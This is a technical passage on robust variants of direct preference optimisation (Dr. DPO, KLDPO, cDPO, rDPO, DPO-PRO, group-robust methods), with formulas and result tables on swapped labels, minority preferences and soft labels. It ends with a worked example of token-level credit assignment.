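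$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -b\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{h_i}{b}\right)\right)$$

Here $b$ is a second coefficient, separate from beta. The gradient is the same as DPO's, except that each pair has a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(h_i/b)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(h_j/b)}$$

A very large $b$ makes all the weights equal and restores DPO. A small $b$ concentrates the weight on the pairs that the policy already ranks most clearly as labelled. Wu and colleagues recommend a default of 1. Adding this weighting to DPO takes one extra line of code.

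They describe this as optimising against the worst case, but their derivation starts from

$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[h]$$

A higher log-likelihood is better, so this maximum selects the nearby distribution that the policy fits best. Training then raises the log-likelihood further. In DRO, the adversary selects the distribution with the highest loss, and training lowers that loss. The two formulas differ only in a sign, so replacing KLDPO's temperature with $-b$ gives the Dr. DPO loss.

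Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a correctly labelled pair with a loss of 0.1 and a swapped pair with a loss of 1.0. The table compares the methods on these pairs, with both $b$ and KLDPO's temperature set to 1. The last column also accounts for DPO's own larger gradient on the high-loss pair.

| Method | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1.0 | Weighted average loss | Push from the high-loss pair, relative to the low-loss pair |
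|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.7 times |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 6.6 times |
| KLDPO | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 16 times |

The worst-case loss cannot be lower than the average loss, so 0.36 is a best case. At this setting the swapped pair still gets more weight than the correct one, though by a smaller margin than in DPO. Wu and colleagues set $b$ to 0.1 in their calculation, which reduces the swapped pair's weight to almost zero.

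Their theoretical guarantee is reversed in the same way. It puts an upper bound on the log-likelihood under a nearby distribution, but protecting users would require a lower bound.

Dr. DPO has a better justification than the one in its original paper. When $b$ is 1, $\exp(h_i)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability. Swapping a label changes a probability of $p$ to $1-p$, so Nishimori and colleagues' argument for symmetric losses also applies, and random swaps of fewer than half of the labels do not change which policy is best. The gradient weights also have the same shape as KTO's, which shrink for outlying examples.

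### Is DPO itself a robust method?

Wu and colleagues also interpret DPO as a form of DRO. They restate the RLHF objective as maximising expected reward over all policies within a KL distance $\eta$ of the reference model. Beta is then the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, and a lower beta corresponds to a larger $\eta$. They conclude that DPO is robust to poor responses in the data used to train the reference model, and that a noisier reference model calls for a lower beta.

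The algebra has the form of a DRO problem, but here too the quantity being maximised is one the developer wants to be high. The policy moves to the distribution with the highest reward, and no adversary tries to lower that reward, so the objective doesn't protect against a worst case.

The formula relating beta to the radius $\eta$, $\beta = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\eta)}$, is accurate only for small radii. If half of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the variance is 0.25. At a beta of 0.1, the formula then implies a radius of 12.5, but the KL divergence of the best policy is only about 0.69. A smaller beta still corresponds to a larger radius, as the formula implies.

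In their experiments, they put poor responses into the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference pairs unchanged. For the film reviews, the poor responses came from GPT-2-large before any fine-tuning. For Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels, they fine-tuned on rejected responses instead of chosen ones. The best beta fell as the share of poor responses rose. When all the fine-tuning reviews were poor, a beta of 0.01 worked better than 0.1.

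Lowering beta when the reference model is bad is useful tuning advice, but it also follows from the ordinary reading of the KL penalty, since there is less reason to stay close to a bad model. The experiments do not show that DPO tolerates poor responses in the preference pairs. Protection against a bad reference model is not automatic either, because the developer has to find the right beta. Lowering beta did not repair the damage from swapping 40% of the labels.

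### Wrong labels or a minority view?

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 raters chose a sympathetic reply over a practical one. If all 100 wanted sympathy and 20 pressed the wrong button, the policy should predict a 100% preference for sympathy. But the 20 may instead have wanted practical steps, in which case 80% is correct for this population and a lower figure may suit users who differ from it. The dataset, and therefore the loss on each pair, is the same in both cases.

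Dr. DPO suits the case where a labeller pressed the wrong button. With enough training on this prompt, it multiplies DPO's log-odds by $b/(b-1)$ when $b$ is above 1. A $b$ of 2 raises the prediction from DPO's 80% to 94%, as halving beta would. At the default $b$ of 1, the prediction approaches 100%, even for a majority of 51%. Under the same training conditions, KLDPO at a temperature of 1 instead lowers the prediction to 67%, as doubling beta would.

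A pair's loss gives some information about whether its label is wrong, but interpreting it requires knowing the error rate and assuming that the policy's predictions are right. If those predictions match true preferences and 20% of labels are swapped at random, then by Bayes' rule a pair with a loss of 1.0 has a 30% chance of being swapped, compared with 3% for a pair with a loss of 0.1. If 40% of labels are swapped, the chance for the high-loss pair rises to 53%. The assumption about the policy may well fail for an under-represented group, because the policy has learned mostly from other people's choices.

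*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) divides test pairs by how common the chosen opinion is in the data and tracks the gap in implicit reward as GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B train. DPO did poorly on minority preferences in these tests. A method that gives less weight to high-loss pairs would reduce the influence of those preferences further.

Researchers disagree about what to call these pairs. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data, but counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generation, includes wrong labels among minority preferences and aims to correct the "negative influence" of the whole group. That is reasonable if the goal is to match the general public's taste, but it gives up on the users whom Xu and colleagues want to protect. Xu and colleagues say their work differs in purpose from Dr.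 DPO, which deals with corrupted data and not with a change of population, but they do not mention that the two methods weight these pairs in opposite directions.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most robust methods weight, smooth or filter pairs, when the right correction for a doubtful pair may be to reverse its label or to treat it as having no preferred response.

Even if every high-loss pair is an error, it matters when in training a method starts to distrust them. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses weights that reduce the influence of suspect data when labels are swapped at a uniform rate. Early in training, such weights remove more correct information than noise, because the policy still gives each response in a pair about a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the paper's condition, the weights are sure to help only once the policy's average probability for the wrong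 choice falls below the share of swapped labels. With 20% of labels swapped, the policy would have to give the correct choices an average probability of more than 80%. Dr. DPO partly avoids the early problem because its weights all start at 1 and diverge only as the losses do.

### Methods that assume an error rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) do not try to infer from the loss which labels are wrong. The developer instead supplies an error rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO and compared it with cDPO, an earlier proposal by Mitchell. Write $m$ for the scaled margin in favour of the labelled choice and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss. The two losses are

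$$\ell_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

cDPO adds a small share of the loss for the opposite label, and rDPO subtracts it. The effect on the gradient is a constant shift. DPO's weight is $\sigma(-m)$, cDPO's is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, and rDPO's is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the two pairs from the earlier example have these weights:

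| Method | Loss of 0.1 | Loss of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −0.005 | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| rDPO | 0.220 | 0.757 |

cDPO's negative weight means that training has started to reduce the margin, because the policy's confidence in the label has passed 90%. In rDPO the push never fades below 0.125, so training keeps widening the margin on a correct pair. It also pushes harder than DPO on a swapped pair, in the wrong direction. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels are in the majority. They prove that the average of the rDPO loss over random swaps equals the DPO loss on the correct label, provided that the assumed error rate is the true one.

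The two methods therefore move the prediction in opposite directions under the same assumption. On the 80–20 vote with an assumed error rate of 10%, cDPO's prediction settles at 74% and rDPO's at 87.5%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 87.5% is correct. With an assumed rate of 20%, rDPO's prediction approaches 100%, which treats all 20 practical votes as mistakes. Setting an error rate still requires a judgement about whether minority votes are mistakes, but makes that judgement explicit.

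Random errors also increase the amount of data needed. According to the theory of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO at an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In the main test of rDPO, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews positively from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels swapped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, while DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. This is a favourable case for rDPO, because the swaps were random and the classifier supplied a single standard of quality.

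They then trained on Anthropic HH without adding errors. rDPO worked best with an assumed error rate of 10%, out of the four they tried. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over the fine-tuned model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

### Tests with swapped labels

Wu and colleagues tested all four methods on Anthropic HH with Pythia-2.8B, a beta of 0.1 and a $b$ of 1. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks the same way as the label. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

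| Method | Accuracy, no swaps | Accuracy, 40% swapped | Win rate, no swaps | Win rate, 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO leads in every column. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead without added swaps to errors already in the dataset, which is consistent with rDPO's best setting of 10%. But Dr. DPO's tendency to amplify majorities could also help on clean data. On Reddit summaries with no reported swaps, its win rate was 62.4% and DPO's was 45.1% when the models always chose the most likely token. That comparison used a beta of 0.5, which limits DPO fairly strictly. On Anthropic HH with 40% of labels swapped, however, Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, slightly below DPO's 8.32, so it did not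 win there by moving further from that model.

Dr. DPO's win rate is also 5 points higher with 40% of the labels swapped than with none, even though its accuracy is 7 points lower. Wu and colleagues do not explain this. They found a smaller rise, from 53.62% to 56.71%, when they repeated the evaluation at a temperature of 0.7.

One possible explanation is that swapped labels weaken the push that training gives the model. With 40% of labels swapped, the correct and incorrect pushes mostly cancel, so the average push at the start is a fifth of its normal strength. If training on the original labels goes too far, a weaker push could produce better text while teaching the model less about ranking responses. Small rises for rDPO in the table, and for IPO at a temperature of 0.7, fit this explanation, but DPO's fall from 54.36% to 49.00% does not. The table has no error bars, so differences between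 training runs could also explain the results, which give no reason to think that wrong labels help.

Later tests by other groups confirm that Dr. DPO improves on DPO when labels are swapped, but its lead over rDPO is less consistent. Zhu and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in two datasets and measured win rates with a GPT judge:

| Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
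| AlpacaFarm, Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 46.9 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| Anthropic HH | 56.8 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 63.5 |

The AlpacaFarm figures are averages over three seeds with standard deviations of about one point, so only Qwen3-4B shows a clear difference between rDPO and Dr. DPO. On Anthropic HH at a noise level of 40%, Zhu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO beat DPO by 8.4 points when errors were equally likely in every pair, and by 5.0 points when they were more common in pairs of similar quality. A wrong label on a near-tie does not produce a high loss, so it is harder to identify with weights based on the loss.

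*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports results for Llama-2-7B trained at three error rates. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses with DPO's on 800 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with ties counted separately. The last column shows results for a simple version of DPO that multiplies each pair's loss by $\sigma(m)$. When $b = 1$, Dr. DPO uses the same weight, apart from rescaling.

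| Task and share swapped | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 20% | 14.1 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 55.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 30% | 11.1 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Reddit summaries, 40% | 11.0 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 49.4 |
| Anthropic HH, 20% | 18.6 | 44.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Anthropic HH, 30% | 14.4 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Anthropic HH, 40% | 13.1 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 37.5 |

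The fixed weight performs about as well as Dr. DPO, which suggests that the benefit comes from giving less weight to contradicted labels rather than from the DRO derivation. Dr. DPO is clearly ahead of rDPO at 20% and 30%. At 40%, rDPO wins slightly more often, but the gap is small for 800 prompts, and Dr. DPO loses less often on Anthropic HH.

Qu and colleagues' method helps to explain the decline at 40%. It trains a small network to set each pair's weight from the pair's two implicit rewards. For Reddit summaries with 20% of labels swapped, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and swapped pairs 0.33. For Anthropic HH with 40% swapped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so even a learned rule based on the policy's rewards barely separated correct labels from wrong ones.

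*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) compares Dr. DPO with DPO-PRO, another distributionally robust method, on UltraFeedback. DPO-PRO beat both DPO and Dr. DPO at the higher of two noise levels, but did slightly worse than the baseline at the lower one.

All these tests create errors artificially and treat the original labels as correct. No group of users holds the swapped preferences, so the tests measure the benefit of ignoring mistakes but not the harm of ignoring a minority.

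Qu and colleagues also tried training the weight network on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs. With 40% of labels swapped, this version won 62.6% of comparisons with DPO on Reddit summaries, well above Dr. DPO's 49.6%. On Anthropic HH it won 39.0%, no better than Dr. DPO. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small set of pairs may not represent the full range of preferences, even if every label in it is right.

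## Can robustness be limited to the part of the data in doubt?

KLDPO and WDPO guard against changes in prompts, responses and labels together. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues object that this makes training too conservative. An adversary with so much freedom can put weight on prompts or responses that rarely occur, and training the policy to handle these cases slows its improvement on ordinary data. They also object that the exact min-max problem is often computationally intractable and that existing algorithms only approximate it.

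The objection applies more to WDPO than to KLDPO. KLDPO only reweights existing pairs and adds almost no computation, although it can still concentrate weight on rare or mislabelled pairs.

### Performance as the radius grows

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović use a total-variation radius, which is the share of probability that the adversary can move. For each batch, they solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights within the radius that maximise the loss, and apply those weights to the gradient. A larger radius gives the adversary more freedom, and at a radius of 1 it can put all the weight on the single pair with the highest loss.

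They trained versions of Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows the accuracy of a separate reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the accuracy of DPO on three sets of comparisons. Only the Unified-Feedback test resembles the training data.

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
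|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model's best gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of its standard error, and at a radius of 0.4 it has lost 11 points. That loss is clear evidence of over-caution. DPO tolerates a much larger radius, so a radius that suits one method may be far too large for another. DPO's accuracy on familiar data also rises up to a radius of 1, where robust training should lower it. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, this is probably because standard DPO had poor settings. Mandal and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study and did little tuning.

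These methods are meant to protect against changes in prompts, but their weights apply to whole pairs. A pair with a common prompt and a wrong label can therefore gain as much weight as one with an unusual prompt.

### DPO-PRO: doubt about the preference alone

DPO-PRO, which Kim and colleagues propose, lets the adversary change only how many raters prefer each response. They reason that developers control how they collect prompts and responses and can reduce uncertainty there by collecting more, but that raters remain inconsistent no matter how many labels developers buy. The first part of this argument fails if users ask about subjects the dataset does not cover, because more data from the same source would not help.

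Let $q$ be the estimated share of raters who prefer the first response, and $p$ the share that the adversary chooses. The chi-squared divergence limits the squared change relative to the variance of a single vote:

$$\frac{(p - q)^2}{q(1 - q)} \le \rho$$

With $m$ for the scaled margin in favour of the first response, the loss for the pair is $p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)$. This is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case lies at one end of the permitted range. The adversary always moves against the policy's current ranking:

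$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } m > 0 \\ \min\big(1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Training can treat $\hat p$ as a constant during each gradient step, so DPO-PRO needs hardly more computation than DPO and solves its own min-max problem exactly.

The two possible losses differ by exactly the margin, since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$. Unless $\hat p$ reaches 0 or 1, the robust loss is therefore

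$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$$

The first two terms are DPO's loss averaged over the raters. The third penalises the policy for confidence in either response. Its coefficient is largest when raters split evenly and zero when they all agree.

In the running example, the scaled margin is 0.3, and the losses for the two possible labels are 0.554 and 0.854. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, the average loss is about 0.644. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move that share by $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.145. The worst-case share is then about 0.555, and the loss rises to about 0.688.

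DPO would widen the margin until the policy predicted a 70% preference, which at a beta of 0.1 means log-ratios about 8.5 apart. DPO-PRO would stop at 55.5%, where the log-ratios are 2.2 apart. In the example they are already 3 apart, so DPO-PRO would bring them closer together. The table shows where the prediction settles for other shares and radii.

| Raters who prefer the first response | Radius 0.008 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 |
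|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 65.9% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 73.1% | 67.4% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.1, the best margin is zero for any pair on which fewer than about 65% of raters agree, because the adversary's range then includes an even split. DPO-PRO can therefore also be too conservative, but only on contested pairs.

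### Where soft labels come from

If a pair has a single label, $q$ is 1 or 0. The penalty's coefficient is then zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO therefore needs soft labels, meaning estimates of $q$ between 0 and 1. To get them, a developer can average the votes of several people or ask a language model to judge the pair several times. A judge model can also give a numerical score or supply the probabilities of its two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into a preference probability.

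An average over a few votes is a noisy estimate. With $n$ independent votes, the standard error of $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so a radius of $1/n$ lets the adversary move $q$ by one standard error. A radius of 0.1 therefore matches the sampling error of ten votes. A few votes may also show no disagreement when raters do disagree. If 70% of all raters prefer one response, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, and DPO-PRO will then add no protection.

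Researchers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested such ratings in HelpSteer3 and concluded that they are related to whether another annotator agrees, but that this does not make them calibrated probabilities.

Even an accurate 70% is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice hides. If 40% of raters prefer the first response and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random, the result is also 70%. Caution does little harm then, because nobody prefers the second response. If 30% of raters do prefer the second response, the low confidence protects them. DPO-PRO applies the same penalty in both cases.

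### Tests of DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with soft labels from a reward model. They added noise by mixing each preference with its opposite. At a noise level of 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66%, and at 0.6 it becomes 42%. The table shows how often each method's response beat the dataset's chosen response, as judged by the reward model and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model, no noise | 0.3 | 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | 0.3 | 0.6 |
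|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO wins consistently only at a noise level of 0.6, which reverses the majority on every pair. All the soft labels then lie between 40% and 60%. At a radius of 0.1, the best margin for every such pair is zero, so the reference model already minimises the loss. DPO-PRO does better because it learns less from the reversed labels.

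The noise level of 0.3 is more realistic because it is within the range of error rates that Zhu and colleagues cite for common datasets. At that level, DPO and Dr. DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO on both measures. Kim and colleagues first wrote that DPO-PRO was ahead on the reward model's scores at every noise level, but corrected this in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*.

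Their second task comes from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers in India by phone. Health workers can call only 210 of 2,100 women each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a formula that sets the priorities, and a simulation shows who would get the calls. GPT-4o-mini judged each of 9,500 pairs of formulas ten times to produce soft labels.

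With Llama 3 8B and a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons with the formulas in the data, against 55.0% for DPO and 40.0% for Dr. DPO. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO-PRO rose to 63.9% and Dr. DPO to 54.8%, while DPO fell to 45.0%. Robustness cannot explain DPO-PRO's gain of almost 29 points with worse labels. At this radius, the noise removes the influence of every pair on which fewer than nine of the judge's ten answers agreed, so the model may have done better because it learned from fewer pairs. Chance differences between training runs could also be large.

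A repeat with Phi-3-mini gave smaller differences. On scoring formulas designed by people, DPO-PRO beat DPO and Dr. DPO at all four radii, with and without noise. The largest radius, 0.3, improved on DPO by 6% without noise and 3% with it. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, a radius of 0.03 did slightly worse than DPO in both conditions. An older method, in which Gemini 2.0 revises its formula after seeing simulated results, beat every trained model on both measures. Its running time grows with the number of women, whereas DPO-PRO's stays constant.

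### Versions that work with single labels

A developer with one label per pair can replace the 1 with 0.9 before applying DPO-PRO. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case share is 0.805 for pairs that the policy ranks as labelled, so DPO-PRO treats those pairs as cDPO would with an assumed error rate of 19.5%.

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang get a similar result directly. Their adversary may reverse up to a share $\rho$ of the labels, which gives the loss $\ell(m) + \rho\max(m, 0)$. When the policy ranks a pair as labelled, this equals cDPO's loss with an error rate of $\rho$, so a $\rho$ of 0.1 stops the prediction at 90%. Otherwise, the loss is the same as DPO's. The penalty no longer depends on how divided the raters are, so it limits confidence on clear pairs as well as contested ones.

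*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends this penalty to rankings of several responses. A list of five has 120 possible orders, but the worst one is always the reverse of the policy's own ranking, so the algorithm can find it just by sorting the responses. In the paper's tests, the method largely preserved performance on clean rankings and helped most when the top ranks were badly corrupted.

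A fixed limit on the change in $q$ also removes the need for soft labels. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) lets the adversary move the preference probability by up to $\rho$ in either direction, which adds $\rho\,|m|$ to the loss. Because this penalty does not contain $q$, one sampled label per pair is enough. With a 70% preference and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the prediction settles at 60%. The method is for online training, so raters or a reward model must judge new responses throughout.

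### Known groups of people

Group robustness treats the mix of people supplying preferences as uncertain. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer knows which group supplied each preference. The method adds the group's name to the prompt, calculates the average loss for each group, and minimises the highest average.

The algorithm gives each group a weight. After drawing a pair, it multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the product of a step size and the pair's loss, with a correction for group size, and then rescales all the weights. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence. A single wrong label hardly changes the average loss of a group with 500 pairs, whereas KLDPO would give that pair more weight.

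Because the prompt names the group, the policy can give different groups different answers instead of finding one compromise. But the developer must also know each user's group. Groups can be topics, such as mathematics and chemistry, which are easier to identify than groups of people.

As with KLDPO, disagreement can keep the loss high however long training lasts. If 60% of one group prefer a response, the group's average loss cannot fall below 0.673, which is only slightly lower than the 0.693 it had before training. Lowering another group's loss below 0.673 then does not improve the worst-group objective. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

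They tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions answered in many countries. They trained Gemma-2B on 309 to 712 questions from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, pairing the country's most popular answer with another chosen at random. Over five runs, group robustness improved the worst group's loss and accuracy compared with standard IPO, and it narrowed the gap between groups. The method increased the weight of the two groups on which the model had been least accurate before preference training. However, the most popular answer always counts as the preferred one, so the method keeps a country's majority view from being neglected in favour of other countries' views, but it does not protect people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

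In simulations with two groups, the method also beat a simple correction for group size, though by less when the groups differed mainly in size. Ramesh and colleagues say their method has no significant advantage over standard training when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

### When the groups are unknown

A developer without group labels can try to infer them. Jian and Yang sorted training examples into six clusters by the similarity of their text. But people who want different answers to the same prompt may not write differently, and raters usually don't write the prompts. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows why accurate groups matter. On a dataset of film ratings, using clusters of users raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gain shrank as the researchers assigned more users to clusters at random, and it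 vanished when all were assigned that way.

Anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to recover the groups. An even vote could come from two halves with opposite tastes or from people who are all indifferent. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot use such data to measure how much raters differ. Two labels from each person are enough, because if the two halves have opposite tastes, each person's answers to two similar comparisons will usually match, while indifferent people's answers will match only half the time.

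*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another remedy from Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend richer feedback, such as preferences among three responses. It also describes algorithms that alternate between guessing each rater's type and training a policy for each type.

### Choosing which part to protect

The methods differ in the information that a developer has to supply.

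| Method | What the adversary can change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | The share of raters who prefer each response | Soft labels and a radius |
| Label penalty in *TPO* | Single labels | A limit on the share of reversed labels |
| Li and colleagues | The preference probability, by a fixed amount | A radius and a source of labels during training |
| Ramesh and colleagues | The proportions of the groups | Group membership, in training and in use |
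| Mandal and colleagues | The weight of each pair | A radius |

Choosing one kind of protection makes sense only if each kind works best against the change it targets. Jian and Yang's experiments can be used to check this, because they ran the three parts of their method (protection for groups, prompts and labels) separately as well as together. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an emotion dataset, then changed the proportions of the clusters, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, or changed the reward behind the preferences. The table shows average accuracy on preference pairs.

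| Method | No change | Groups changed | Prompts changed | Preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| Group part only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Prompt part only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Label part only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| All three parts | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 |

The group part, which is equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, was barely better than the other two parts when the groups changed. When preferences changed, the prompt part scored 2.1 points above DPO and the label part only 0.4 above. WDPO, which does not separate the sources of change, also beat the label part there. But on Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO scored 1.6 points below DPO when preferences changed, as we would expect if the over-caution objection is right. The models were small and the changes were simulated, but the results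 give little support to the idea that a developer can identify the doubtful part of the data and protect only that part.

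## What is lost when a whole response gets one judgement?

Robust methods change how much each pair, label or group counts in training, but most of them do not distinguish between parts of a response. DPO, KTO and direct reward optimisation do not either. A correct step in a bad response therefore gets the same training signal as the mistake that made the response bad.

### One coefficient for every token

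The limit follows from the way a response's log-probability adds up over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose that a loss $\ell$ depends on the policy only through the log-ratio $h_\theta(x, y)$ of the whole response. The reference model is frozen, so the chain rule gives

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell = c\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad c = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_\theta(x, y)}$$

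The coefficient $c$ is a single number for the whole response, so training pushes the probability of every token up if $c$ is positive and down if it is negative. The table gives the value of $c$ for the running example, in which the good response has a log-ratio of +2 and the bad one −1.

| Method | Coefficient on every token | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | +0.043 | −0.043 |
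| KTO | $\pm\lambda_y\,\beta\,s(1-s)$ | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Direct reward optimisation | $\tau$ times the residual | +0.020 | −0.050 |
| KLDPO and Dr. DPO | DPO's coefficient times the pair's weight | varies | varies |

WDPO is a partial exception because the gradient of its penalty can differ from token to token. However, that gradient depends on how sensitive the loss is to the wording and does not indicate which step was wrong.

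Tokens with the same coefficient can change by different amounts. If the policy gives a token a probability of $p$, the push on that token's own score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to $1 - p$. A token with a probability of 0.3 gets 70 times the push of one with a probability of 0.99. Training therefore mostly changes the tokens the model was unsure about and does little to correct mistakes it made confidently.

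### Four correct steps and one mistake

A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, burns 8 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 4 and sells each bag for $3. The ingredients cost $20. A model works out the profit as follows:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls
2. 72 − 8 = 64 rolls left
3. 64 ÷ 4 = 14 bags
4. 14 × 3 = 42 dollars
5. 42 − 20 = 22 dollars

The third step should give 16 bags, which would make the profit $28. The arithmetic in the last two steps is correct, but it uses the wrong number from the third step.

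If each step has ten tokens, a "bad" label lowers the probability of 50 tokens, 40 of which are in correct steps. Suppose for simplicity that one update lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. Each step then becomes about 10% less likely. A correct solution that opens with the same two steps loses 18% of its probability from those steps alone, before the division.

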